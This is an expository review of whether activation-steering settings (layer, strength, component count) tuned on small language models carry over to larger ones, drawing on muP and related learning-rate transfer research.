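# Can steering settings tuned on a small language model be carried over to a larger one?

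## What are the settings, and what would count as predictable transfer?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model generates text, an engineer adds a fixed vector to the numbers inside the network, which shifts the output toward or away from some behaviour, such as flattering the user or refusing a request. The engineer has to choose how strongly to push, at which layer of the network, and through how many of its parts. Engineers mostly choose these settings by trial and error, which takes many runs. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tuned steering for seven behaviours on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by trying every layer at two strengths and then nine layers at nine strengths. A model with 32 layers would need more than a hundred test runs per behaviour, not counting checks for side effects.

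Each of those runs takes much more compute on a much larger model. It would be convenient to search on a small model (the source) and use the resulting settings on the large one (the target). People who train language models already do this for settings such as the learning rate, using scaling rules known as the maximal update parametrization, or µP. Whether the same approach works for steering depends partly on what counts as success.

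### Where the vector goes in

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and the count of numbers in it is the model's width: 4,096 in Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from Meta that appears in many steering experiments. The residual stream passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this case, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of heads (again 32 per layer in Llama 2 7B) that bring in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward block consists of neurons and works on each position by itself. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write out what a layer does to the residual stream h, and in simplified notation it takes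 two steps:

m = h + Attention(N(h))

new h = m + FeedForward(N(m))

N stands for normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the block reads it. Layers only add to the stream, so a vector that enters at layer 13 is still part of the sum at layer 32 unless later layers cancel it. Because each block reads a normalized copy, the new vector's effect depends on its size relative to what is already in the stream. A vector of length 5 has a large effect in a stream of length 10 and very little in a stream of length 200. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models that normalize before each block, while the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that normalize both before and after.

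Steering replaces h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the raw coefficient, sets how far to move along it. A negative α pushes the other way. The usual source of v is a difference of means: average the residual stream over examples that show a behaviour, average it over examples that do not, and subtract.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, turned this into contrastive activation addition (CAA), the recipe that most later work follows. To steer sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the engineer starts with multiple-choice questions in which one answer is sycophantic and the other is not. The engineer makes two copies of each question, each ending in the letter of a different answer, runs both through the model, and records the residual stream at that final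 letter. Because the copies are otherwise identical, subtracting one recording from the other removes most of what is unrelated to sycophancy. The average of these differences over hundreds of questions is v. During generation, the engineer adds αv at every position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues did this at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and asked the model about a proposal to eat only dessert at every meal. With α = 2 the model called it a great idea, while with α = −2 it declined to recommend the diet and brought up sugar, calories and fat.

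### Three settings and how they go wrong

The coefficient α is useful only within a range. If it is too small, the behaviour does not appear. If it is too large, the text becomes incoherent, which is why Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that as α grows without limit, normalization removes everything except the steering direction, and the next-word probabilities no longer depend on the prompt. When they steered models toward joy at α = 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Prediction error also rises at much smaller values. For small α, they proved in a simplified model that the increase grows with α², so doubling α roughly quadruples it, and they measured the same U-shape around zero in real language models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered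 models toward concepts such as Paris and found that the effect rises with strength, peaks, and then declines as the output degrades.

Steering at a badly chosen layer can do nothing. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a classifier could recognize concepts from the activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. So an engineer cannot choose the layer just by finding where a classifier can recognize the concept. Steering too late also weakens the effect, at least for the behaviours in the CAA experiments. When Panickssery and colleagues applied vectors from layer 13 at other layers, the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information.

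The component count is the number of attention heads, individual neurons, learned features (directions that a separately trained network picks out of the activations) or layers that an intervention changes. This setting is easy to overlook in CAA, which adds one vector to the whole residual stream at a single layer. An intervention on too few components may not steer the model at all. When Wu and colleagues held one of the neurons most selective for a concept at a fixed value, the output got worse and the concept did not appear, whereas a direction spread across the whole population of neurons did steer the model. An intervention on too many components can be too strong because their effects add up. Adding the same vector at ten layers puts roughly ten times as much of it into the residual stream, so a coefficient that has a mild effect at one layer could ruin the output when used at ten.

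The settings therefore interact, so the best strength depends on the layer and the component count. An operating point is one combination of layer, strength and component count. Panickssery and colleagues first searched for the best layer at a constant multiplier, then varied the multiplier at that layer. They acknowledge that this could have skewed the choice of layer, since the residual stream grows as it passes through the network and different layers may need different strengths.

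### Degrees of success

Transfer would be easiest if settings that work well on the small model, such as layer 13 and α = 1, also worked unchanged on larger ones. Panickssery and colleagues came close to testing this. Layer 13 was about the best in their 7B model, and layer 14 or 15 was usually the best in their 13B model, but they also ran the 13B model at layer 13 with α = 1. The score for corrigibility (accepting correction and modification by humans) rose from 0.57 to 0.83, as intended, but the score for sycophancy, which should also have risen, fell from 0.63 to 0.60. This is not conclusive, because sycophancy may simply have been hard to raise in that model at any layer.

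*A formula that converts the numbers* would be almost as useful. Its inputs should be facts about the target model that are easy to look up or record from a few ordinary prompts, such as the number of layers or the typical length of the residual stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) converts strength in this way, expressing it as a fraction of the current activation's length, on the grounds that one fixed α would be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. This puts the paper's three models on a common scale, but the best value on that scale may still differ between them, and the experiments sweep eleven strengths from 0 to 1.

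If no formula works, *a quick measurement on the target* may still predict the setting. It has to be made for each behaviour in each large model, but it avoids the full search. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* scores each layer by how well a concept lines up with the model's output projection, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next word. For four of five families of concepts, steering at the top-scoring layer worked as well, or nearly as well, as steering at the best layer.

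In the weakest case, *only the tuning procedure carries over*. Raj applied one protocol to four models and found working operating points in each, but these differed between models, and Raj concludes that selection has to remain model-specific. A reliable procedure is useful, but it saves none of the runs on the large model, and it would be a stretch to call it predicting the settings. Transfer may also differ by setting, so a formula could give the right layer while the strength still needs a search.

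### Putting a number on it

Transfer loss measures how much an engineer gives up by not retuning. It is the target model's score with settings tuned on the target, minus its score with settings carried over from the source model. In an example with invented figures, an engineer wants to reduce sycophancy and counts how many of 100 test answers from the large model are both honest and fluent.

| Large model (invented figures) | Good answers out of 100 |
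|---|---|
| No steering | 50 |
| Small model's settings, unchanged | 58 |
| Small model's settings, converted by a formula | 72 |
| Settings tuned on the large model | 75 |

Steering can raise this model's score by 25 points. The unchanged settings raise it by 8 and the converted settings by 22, so their transfer losses are 17 and 3 points. With only 100 answers, a 3-point loss is within the noise. The calculation does not use the small model's own score.

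Research on training has a close counterpart. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, define a "transfer suboptimality gap" as the extra loss that a very wide network incurs when it trains with the best settings of a narrower one. They distinguish this gap from the difference between the two networks' best settings. That difference can be large with little effect on the score if the score is nearly flat around its peak, but even a small difference lowers the score noticeably if the peak is sharp. Near a smooth peak, doubling the error in a setting roughly quadruples the drop in score. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) separates a further quantity, the gap in performance between networks of different widths when each has its own best settings, which can be large even when transfer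 loss is zero.

The hard part for steering is agreeing on which score to use. Raj chose coefficients to keep losses on three standard benchmarks within a fixed limit. With a limit of 3 percentage points, the chosen settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not among the three, by about 10 points on average. Most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. Transfer loss could therefore be near zero on one score and large on another.

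### Neighbouring questions

An engineer can carry the settings over without the vector, by building a fresh vector on the large model and reusing only the layer, the strength and the component count. Moving the vector itself between models of different widths takes some kind of translation, because a vector of 3,584 numbers from Qwen2.5 7B can't be added to the 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B. Building the vector is the quick part, and took Panickssery and colleagues under five minutes on one graphics processor. They also moved vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B to the chat version with considerable success, but those two models have the same size and shape, so the result doesn't show what happens when the models differ in size.

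Evidence that steering works less well on larger models doesn't show whether settings carry over. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered refusal in models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that the largest achievable change shrank with size. In the invented example, suppose that steering could gain at most 5 points on the large model and that the carried-over settings gained all 5. Steering would be weak, but the transfer loss would be zero. Poorly tuned settings can also make steering look weaker than it is. Ali and colleagues searched over layers in each model but not over strengths, so if larger models need stronger steering, some of the decline they measured could come from not retuning the strength.

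### Size is rarely the only difference

Ghosh and colleagues' theory holds the data, the optimizer and the rest of the training procedure fixed and changes only the network's width. But in the model families that steering researchers can download, each size is a separate training run, and developers often change the recipe along with the size. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens and the 1-billion version on 2 trillion, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). In Gemma 4, the two smallest models use a different embedding scheme from the larger ones, and one of the larger ones is a mixture of experts, which activates only part of its parameters for each token.

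Some small models are derived from larger ones. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 8B, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new Llama 3.2 brings tiny models to mobile devices*, and then trained them on outputs of the 8B and 70B models, according to the model information that NVIDIA hosts. Settings might carry over unusually well within such a family, for reasons that have little to do with scale.

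The Qwen3 models look more uniform because all sizes saw a similar volume of training text, but the five smaller dense models (those without experts) then learned their chat behaviour by imitating the larger ones. Wu and colleagues avoided that problem by using the versions from before this stage, though they still warn that any trend across Qwen3 sizes comes from comparing separate training runs. The number of layers also grows unevenly with model size. The 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers, while the 14B has 40 and the 32B has 64.

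The nearest thing to a controlled experiment is the Pythia suite, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for this kind of research and describe in *Pythia* (2023). It has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Depth and width do not always grow together (the 410M model has 24 layers and the 1.0B model has 16), but two pairs come close to varying width alone. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. The only other difference within each pair is a small one in learning rate. Pythia models have had no chat training, however, so they are poorly suited to studying refusal or sycophancy as users encounter them.

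## How do training hyperparameters transfer across model size?

Training adjusts a network's weights (the numbers in its matrices) in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures prediction error. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move in one step. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the loss stops falling or rises sharply. Like the steering coefficient, the learning rate has a useful range and a best value within it. Engineers used to guess the best rate for large models from experience with small ones, and they often guessed poorly.

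### Why the best learning rate drifts

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), the paper that turned µP into a practical method, trained small image classifiers with hidden layers of 256 to 8,192 neurons, using the standard initialization (the rule for choosing the random starting weights) from common software libraries. The best learning rate differed by roughly a factor of ten between the narrowest and widest networks. With the narrowest network's best rate, the widest one performed very badly or failed to train at all. The best rate shifted with width in the same way for transformers.

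A hidden layer of width n multiplies its input vector x by an n × n weight matrix W. Each entry of the output y = Wx is a sum of n products, so a wider layer adds up more terms. At the start of training, the weights are random and unrelated to x, so positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the sum grows only as √n. Standard initialization compensates by giving each weight a typical size of 1/√n. If the entries of x have a size of about 1, this keeps the entries of y near 1 at any width.

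A training step then adds a change ΔW to the matrix. The optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) computes ΔW from the same inputs that pass through the matrix, so the products of ΔW with x tend to share a sign and add up instead of cancelling. Their sum grows in proportion to n. A learning rate that changes a narrow network's outputs by a sensible amount will therefore change a wide network's outputs far too much, and standard initialization does not prevent this.

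### The µP rule for a hidden matrix

µP requires the entries of both y and its change Δy to keep a constant size as n grows. What this means for the learning rate depends on the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for language models (mostly in a variant called AdamW), divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. The gradient is the direction and steepness of the change in loss. After the division, every weight moves by about η per step, however steep the gradient was. One entry of the change in output is then

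Δyᵢ = Σⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ xⱼ ≈ constant × n × η

and it stays the same size only if η shrinks in proportion to 1/n:

η = η_base × n_base / n

Suppose the best learning rate at a width of 1,024 is 0.001 (an invented figure). Each weight moves by 0.001 in a step, and if all 1,024 products had the same sign, they would add up to about 1, which is as large as y. At a width of 8,192, the same learning rate would give a sum of about 8. Dividing the rate by 8, to 0.000125, brings the sum back to about 1. The starting weights are also smaller in the wider network, typically about 1/91 instead of 1/32, so the step relative to the size of the weights falls only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

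In practice, the products do not all have the same sign. The rule still holds if the degree of agreement is the same at every width, because partial agreement then changes only the constant.

Other parts of the network follow different rules. Under Adam, input weights and biases keep the same learning rate at every width. Output weights follow the 1/n rule and also start out smaller than usual, and attention divides its scores by the head's dimension d instead of √d. With plain gradient descent, which does not rescale gradients, the hidden matrix keeps the same learning rate at every width. Correcting only the overall learning rate does not achieve the same thing. In *Tensor Programs V*, wide transformers with standard parametrization did worse than µP transformers of the same width, even with a tuned learning rate. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) use a simpler recipe in *Weight Decay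 may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They scale the learning rate layer by layer and leave out the special treatment of outputs and attention, citing earlier experiments in which this worked equally well or better.

### Tuning at 40 million parameters, training at 6.7 billion

The procedure in *Tensor Programs V* is to set up the large model in µP, tune a smaller version of it, and copy the settings across. The paper first shows that four settings had stable optima on small transformers. These were the learning rate, the schedule by which it changes during training, the initialization scale and a multiplier on the output layer. The paper then tests the method on well-known language models. Settings tuned on a model of 13 million parameters gave better results than those published for BERT-large, which has 350 million, and the tuning took about as much compute as training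 BERT-large once. Settings tuned on a model of 40 million parameters gave better results than those published for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run.

These comparisons show that the copied settings were good, but they don't measure the transfer loss, because that would require tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model directly, which the paper considers infeasible. The paper lists dropout and weight decay, which are used to prevent overfitting, among the settings that do not transfer. It reports that the other settings also carry over to different depths, batch sizes and training lengths, but the evidence for this comes only from experiments on transformers.

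Developers adopted µP anyway. Kosson and colleagues list Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM and Falcon-H1 among the openly documented models that used some variant of it, and report that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4.

### A proof, for a simple network

For several years, there was only an intuitive explanation for why the best learning rate under µP stays nearly the same as width grows. µP lets every layer learn as much as it can without becoming unstable, so in the limit of infinite width no other parametrization should train better, and the best settings should converge as the network does. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gave the first proof.

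The proof covers a network that is a chain of matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. Gradient descent trains it with squared error as the loss, using the full, fixed dataset at every step. Only the hidden matrices are trained, while the first and last layers keep their random starting values (Hayou notes that the result extends to training them too). After one step, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. As the width grows, the coefficients of η² and all higher powers shrink to zero, so the loss becomes a parabola in η, and Hayou gives an exact formula for its minimum. The best learning rate at width n differs from this limit by an amount on the order of 1/√n, so going from a width of 1,024 to 8,192 would cut the typical difference by a factor of about 2.8.

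Hayou also proves that the best learning rate converges to a constant above zero after any fixed number of steps. This matters because under standard parametrization it converges to zero, and a network with a learning rate of zero learns nothing. The theorem does not cover nonlinear layers, attention or Adam. Hayou's simulations with other activation functions and optimizers provide some evidence that the result holds more widely, but for real language models transfer remains an empirical finding.

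For transfer to be useful, the best learning rate must also converge quickly enough as the network grows. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* takes up Ghosh and colleagues' point that it has to converge quickly compared with how quickly performance levels off. Otherwise, the performance lost by using the small network's rate can cancel what the large network gains from its extra width.

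### Depth needs its own rule

A deeper transformer adds more terms to the residual stream, since every block adds its output. Most rules for depth multiply each of these outputs by a factor that shrinks with the number of blocks L:

new h = h + L⁻ᵃ × F(h)

Here F is an attention or feed-forward block and a is an exponent that the designer chooses. Yi (2026) explains in *MuCon* that if the blocks' outputs are unrelated to one another, the variance of their sum grows as L to the power 1 − 2a. In that case, a must be at least 1/2 to keep the residual stream from growing without limit as the network gets deeper. Greg Yang and colleagues proposed Depth-µP in 2023, which uses a = 1/2. They argued that this value worked best in practice but that no value would give true transfer across depth.

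Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Don't be lazy*. Their parametrization, CompleteP, sets a = 1. They base this choice on how a training step changes the output of a block, where the signal passes through at least two matrices in a row. When both matrices change, one part of the change in output is proportional to each matrix's change taken separately, and the other part comes from the two changes multiplied together. The ratio of the second part to the first scales as L to the power a − 1. With a = 1/2, going from 2 layers to 128 makes this ratio eight times smaller. Very deep networks then learn almost as if each block were a linear function of its weights, which researchers call lazy learning. A learning rate that was best for a shallow network, where both parts matter, may not be best for a deep one. With a = 1, the ratio does not depend on depth.

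The experiments support the argument. Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. As depth increased, the best learning rate and initialization scale stayed the same under CompleteP but changed under standard parametrization, µP and a = 1/2. In longer runs, with 20 training tokens per parameter, the choice of learning rate mattered less under every scheme, but CompleteP still reached the lowest loss without retuning. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than µP at 32 layers, the most efficient shape, and 34.4% less at 179 layers.

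Dey and colleagues attribute the growing gap to µP's settings moving further from their best values as layers are added. This probably explains much of the gap, but CompleteP also changes how the network computes, so the saving doesn't measure transfer loss alone. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) extends depth transfer to newer optimizers that control the size of each matrix update as a whole.

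In another line of research, the right learning rate falls steeply as depth increases. Jelassi and colleagues showed in 2023 that in plain feed-forward networks it is proportional to L^(−3/2), where L is the depth. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to convolutional and residual networks. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to transformers, counting each pair of attention and feed-forward blocks as two units of depth. By this law, a network four times as deep needs one eighth of the learning rate, whereas under CompleteP with AdamW, the learning rate for the hidden matrices needs no correction for depth.

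The two results apply to different training setups, so they don't contradict each other. The derivation of the −3/2 law assumes plain gradient descent and initializes the residual branches in a way that corresponds to a = 1/2. It defines the right learning rate as the one that gives the average change in the network's activations a fixed size in the first step. CompleteP uses AdamW and a different multiplier, and Dey and colleagues judge learning rates by the loss at the end of training. A depth exponent is therefore valid only for the training setup it came from. An engineer who used the −3/2 law to scale a CompleteP model to four times its depth would set the learning rate eight times too low.

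### Long runs and weight decay

The 1/n rule assumes that the change ΔW aligns with the inputs better than W does, by a factor that grows as √n. Kosson and colleagues measured both alignments while training Llama-type language models and found that this holds only briefly at the start of training. The ratio of the two alignments soon fell to about 1 at every width.

One reason is that modern training batches are large. Each batch in these experiments contained 1,048,576 tokens, while the matrices had at most 6,144 inputs. With so many tokens, a token's own contribution to the update affects its output less than the combined contributions of all the others, and how those contributions add up does depend on width. Also, after enough steps the weights consist mostly of accumulated past updates, so they align with the inputs about as well as the next update does.

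Once the ratio is 1 at every width, wide and narrow networks should take steps of the same relative size. µP instead prescribes smaller relative steps for the wide network, 2.8 times smaller in the example with widths 1,024 and 8,192. Yet transfer often works in practice, which Kosson and colleagues attribute to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under AdamW, the weights eventually reach a size at which this shrinkage balances their growth. From then on, the relative step size depends only on η × λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient.

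If µP divides the learning rate by 8 and the weight decay λ stays the same, as it does by default in the PyTorch library, the product of the two falls by a factor of 8 and the relative step by a factor of 2.8. Multiplying λ by 8, a variant called independent weight decay, keeps the product and the relative step constant. When Kosson and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with the default. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) had already found that, with the default, the smallest model's best learning rate was not the best for larger ones. With independent weight decay, the best combination of learning rate and λ seemed to transfer, but the best learning rate at one fixed value of λ did not.

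On this account, the lasting benefit of µP's learning-rate rule is a gentler start for wide networks. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing the rule with a slow, exponential warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises. Transfer was good in some runs, but the warm-up needed tuning and training was less stable at high learning rates. A conventional linear warm-up did not work as well, even when it took up half the run.

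*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) confirms that the best peak learning rate transfers across widths under µP in mixture-of-experts models, but it still falls as runs get longer. To correct for this, the paper divides the learning rate by the cube root of the increase in training length, so a run eight times as long should use half the rate. Anyone who tunes on short runs of a small model and then trains a large one for much longer needs a similar correction on top of µP.

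### Width without depth

In *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (November 2026) tested how µP's width rule works when the larger network is also much deeper. They tuned a learning rate on a small image transformer with a width of 128 and 12 layers. They then used µP to carry it to four larger networks, which they trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, without further tuning. For comparison, they trained the same networks with standard parametrization and settings tuned for each one.

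| Network | Accuracy with µP, settings carried over (%) | Accuracy with settings tuned on the network (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.22 | 79.82 | 0.60 |
| ViT-B | 79.84 | 80.12 | 0.28 |
| Swin-T | 79.39 | 80.41 | 1.02 |
| Swin-B | 79.90 | 82.49 | 2.59 |

The first three networks are about as deep as the small one, and they lost a point or less. ViT-B lost the least, although it is six times as wide as the small network. Swin-B, which has 18 blocks in its third stage alone, lost 2.59 points. Its training accuracy was also low, and its test accuracy stalled until the learning rate decayed late in the run, so the authors suspect that the steps were too large for the deep stage.

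This was a harsh test because the dataset changed along with the model size. Hou and colleagues tuned on CIFAR, which has much smaller images than ImageNet. Each ImageNet figure comes from a single run, and the tuned networks did not use µP either, so the differences only approximate the transfer loss. The researchers were also promoting their own method, which reached 82.16% on Swin-B with one fixed setting and no correction for depth. The pattern still matches the theory's prediction, because the µP rules they used do not cover depth. They did not try CompleteP.

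### Fitting a curve instead

µP derives its exponents from an argument about how sums grow. The rival approach measures them: train models of several sizes on several amounts of data, find the best learning rate for each, fit a formula, and extrapolate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two directly. To build the formula, they trained mixture-of-experts models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters at up to seven learning rates. They found that the loss traced roughly a parabola against the logarithm of the learning rate, so a handful of runs was enough to locate each minimum. The best rate came out proportional to

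N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. The exponent for data is close to the cube-root rule for longer runs, even though the setups differed.

Zhou and colleagues then trained models of 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, setting the learning rate with either the formula or µP. For µP, they started from a 2-billion-parameter proxy and included later improvements, among them CompleteP's residual scaling and adjustments for weight decay and training length. The formula gave better results at both sizes. After a final phase of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with µP on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, it scored 42.8%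 with the formula and 40.6% with µP.

Zhou and colleagues think this is because newer architectures already solve some of the problems µP addresses. One of these is that attention scores grow too large in wide networks with standard parametrization. The models in this comparison use QK-Norm, which normalizes the query and key vectors that attention compares, and their attention scores didn't grow too large even without µP. When Zhou and colleagues left QK-Norm out of the calculation, the scores did. They also tuned separate learning rates for the embeddings, the hidden matrices, the output layer and the router (which assigns tokens to experts), and gained almost nothing over a single rate for the whole model.

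The result is a serious challenge to µP for models of this kind, but the fitted formula has weaknesses too. It requires training runs at several sizes, and its exponents may not apply to another architecture or schedule. Zhou and colleagues tested only mixture-of-experts models and one type of schedule, and they did not look for the scale at which the extrapolation fails. If the formula fails, an engineer can do little except fit a new one, whereas if µP fails, the engineer can check its assumptions one at a time. Kosson and colleagues traced µP's failure to alignment this way.

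### What made transfer work

Transfer by rule has worked in model families where one rule sets up every member. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that µP and standard parametrization differ only in how they relate one width to another, and that their constants can always be chosen so that the two agree exactly at one width. A single model therefore cannot be an example of µP by itself. Several of the families that steering researchers use are not set up by one rule, because their recipe changes with size.

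The rule also has to hold the right quantity constant across model sizes. For the learning rate, that quantity seems to be how much a layer's outputs change in each step, relative to the size of those outputs. The best evidence is the runs with independent weight decay. They departed from µP's prescription for most of training, but they kept the relative change in outputs about equal across widths, and the learning rate transferred. A rule for steering strength would need its own quantity to hold constant.

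Transfer also requires the best setting to stop changing as models grow, which is hard to verify from small models alone. Hou and colleagues' method sets the learning rates of most matrices through a single constant. On CIFAR, the best value of that constant was the same for networks with widths from 128 to 256, and it was still nearly right at 384. From 512 upward the best value was lower, and keeping the old one greatly reduced accuracy. Halving the constant recovered most of the loss. Hou and colleagues mainly suspect the small dataset and a regularization recipe designed for narrow networks, since the original value worked on ImageNet at a width of 768. Whatever the cause, there was little sign of the change in tests up to a width of 384.

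## Does the theory behind training transfer say anything about steering?

µP has no rule for steering. It does fix how large a network's activations are at each width, though, and how hard an engineer has to push depends on how large the activations are. This is enough to work out how a steering coefficient should change between a narrow network and a wide one. The derivation is an inference from µP's assumptions, and nobody has tested it directly. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, use the same kind of scaling argument for a related problem, the training of steering vectors.

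### From width to coefficient

Under µP, the entries of the residual stream h keep a constant typical size as the width n grows. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so if each entry has a typical size of s,

length of h ≈ s × √n

Suppose that the entries of a difference-of-means vector v also keep a constant typical size, d, because the concept shifts each entry by about as much in a wide network as in a narrow one. The length of v is then about d × √n, and the relative strength is

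α × d√n / (s√n) = α × d / s

The width cancels, so the same α gives the same relative strength at every width.

Researchers often rescale the steering vector to a length of 1 before using it. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes this as typical and explains that it makes α comparable across steering vectors. But the relative strength is then α / (s√n), so α has to grow in proportion to √n to keep the relative strength constant.

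Increasing the width from 2,048 to 8,192 multiplies n by 4 and √n by 2. The table shows an example with invented entry sizes of 1 for the residual stream and 0.1 for the steering vector.

| | Width 2,048 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual stream | 45.3 | 90.5 |
| Length of the difference-of-means vector | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| α for a relative strength of 20%, difference-of-means vector | 2 | 2 |
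| α for a relative strength of 20%, unit-length vector | 9.1 | 18.1 |

An engineer who copied the unit-length coefficient of 9.1 to the wider model would steer it half as hard as intended, which would probably be too weak but would do little damage. Copying 18.1 from the wider model to the narrower one would steer it twice as hard as intended, which is riskier.

Bao and colleagues also conclude that α stays at a constant order of magnitude for difference-of-means vectors. They see this as a drawback because the theory doesn't give the constant's value, so the engineer still has to search for it. This is true when working with a single model. For transfer, the engineer can do the search on the small model, so the value matters less than whether it is the same in both models.

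### Why relative strength is the quantity to match

RMSNorm, the normalization that Llama and Qwen models apply before each block, divides the residual stream by its length, multiplies it by √n, and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If h and αv both become ten times longer, the result is exactly the same. Leaving out the learned factors, and writing r for the relative strength,

N(h + αv) = √n × (direction of h + r × direction of v) / (length of that sum)

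If the steering vector v is at right angles to the activation h, a relative strength r of 0.2 turns the normalized vector by about 11 degrees, and an r of 1 turns it by 45 degrees. The raw coefficient and the model's width affect the next block only through r.

Matching r is not quite enough, because the turn also depends on the angle between v and h. If v points the same way as h, adding it makes the stream longer, but the next block reads the same vector as before. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares two steering methods that both keep the activation's length fixed but rotate individual tokens by different amounts. The methods differ in how well they balance steering against output quality, so length alone can't explain when steering is stable.

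### Do concept vectors keep pace with the residual stream?

The least certain step in the derivation is that the entries of v keep a constant size. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) provide some indirect support in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained image classifiers and transformers of many widths under µP and compared what the networks had learned. One measure was the feature kernel, a table that lists, for each pair of inputs, the inner product of their activation vectors divided by the width.

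The kernel determines the length of a difference-of-means vector v. The squared length of v, divided by n, equals the average kernel value among the examples with the behaviour, plus the average among the examples without it, minus twice the average across the two groups. If the kernel stops changing as the network gets wider, the length of v must grow as √n, as the derivation assumes.

Vyas and colleagues found that the kernels, the attention patterns and the networks' outputs on individual test examples all converged. For transformers that made one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a width of about 4,000 was enough to come close to the limit. But the transformer kernels came from the feed-forward blocks, not the residual stream. The narrower language models also drifted away from the wider ones later in training, so longer runs required greater width for agreement.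 Public language models train on vastly more text than Wikitext-103, so models of different sizes could agree much less closely.

The convergence of outputs suggests a more general argument. Adding αv to the residual stream is one more computation on the network's own activations. If everything the network computes converges as the width grows, its response to αv should converge too. The best α would then approach a fixed value, as the best learning rate does under µP. This is also an inference, and it applies only if depth, data and training procedure stay the same.

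### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues make no assumption about parametrization. They analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, such as lowercase and capital letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other. The model has no layers. It stores one freely adjustable vector h for each context, and a matrix W turns h into logits, the scores used to compute next-token probabilities. They assume that training succeeded perfectly, so the model's probabilities equal those in the data.

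Steering changes the logits from Wh to Wh + αWv. Because v is a difference between two averages, Wv is the average logits over contexts with the concept minus the average logits over contexts without it. In a perfectly trained model, logits are log-probabilities plus a constant that has no effect on the output. Steering therefore adds α × M(z) to the logit of each token z, where M(z) is a log-odds term:

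M(z) = average log-probability of z with the concept − average log-probability of z without it

After steering, the probability of z is proportional to its old probability times e^(αM(z)). Suppose that "laughter" has a probability of 8% after every joyful context and 1% after every other context (invented figures). Then M is ln 8, or about 2.1. Steering with α = 1 multiplies the word's probability by 8, and α = 2 multiplies it by 64, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A word equally likely in both kinds of context has an M of zero, so only the rescaling affects its probability.

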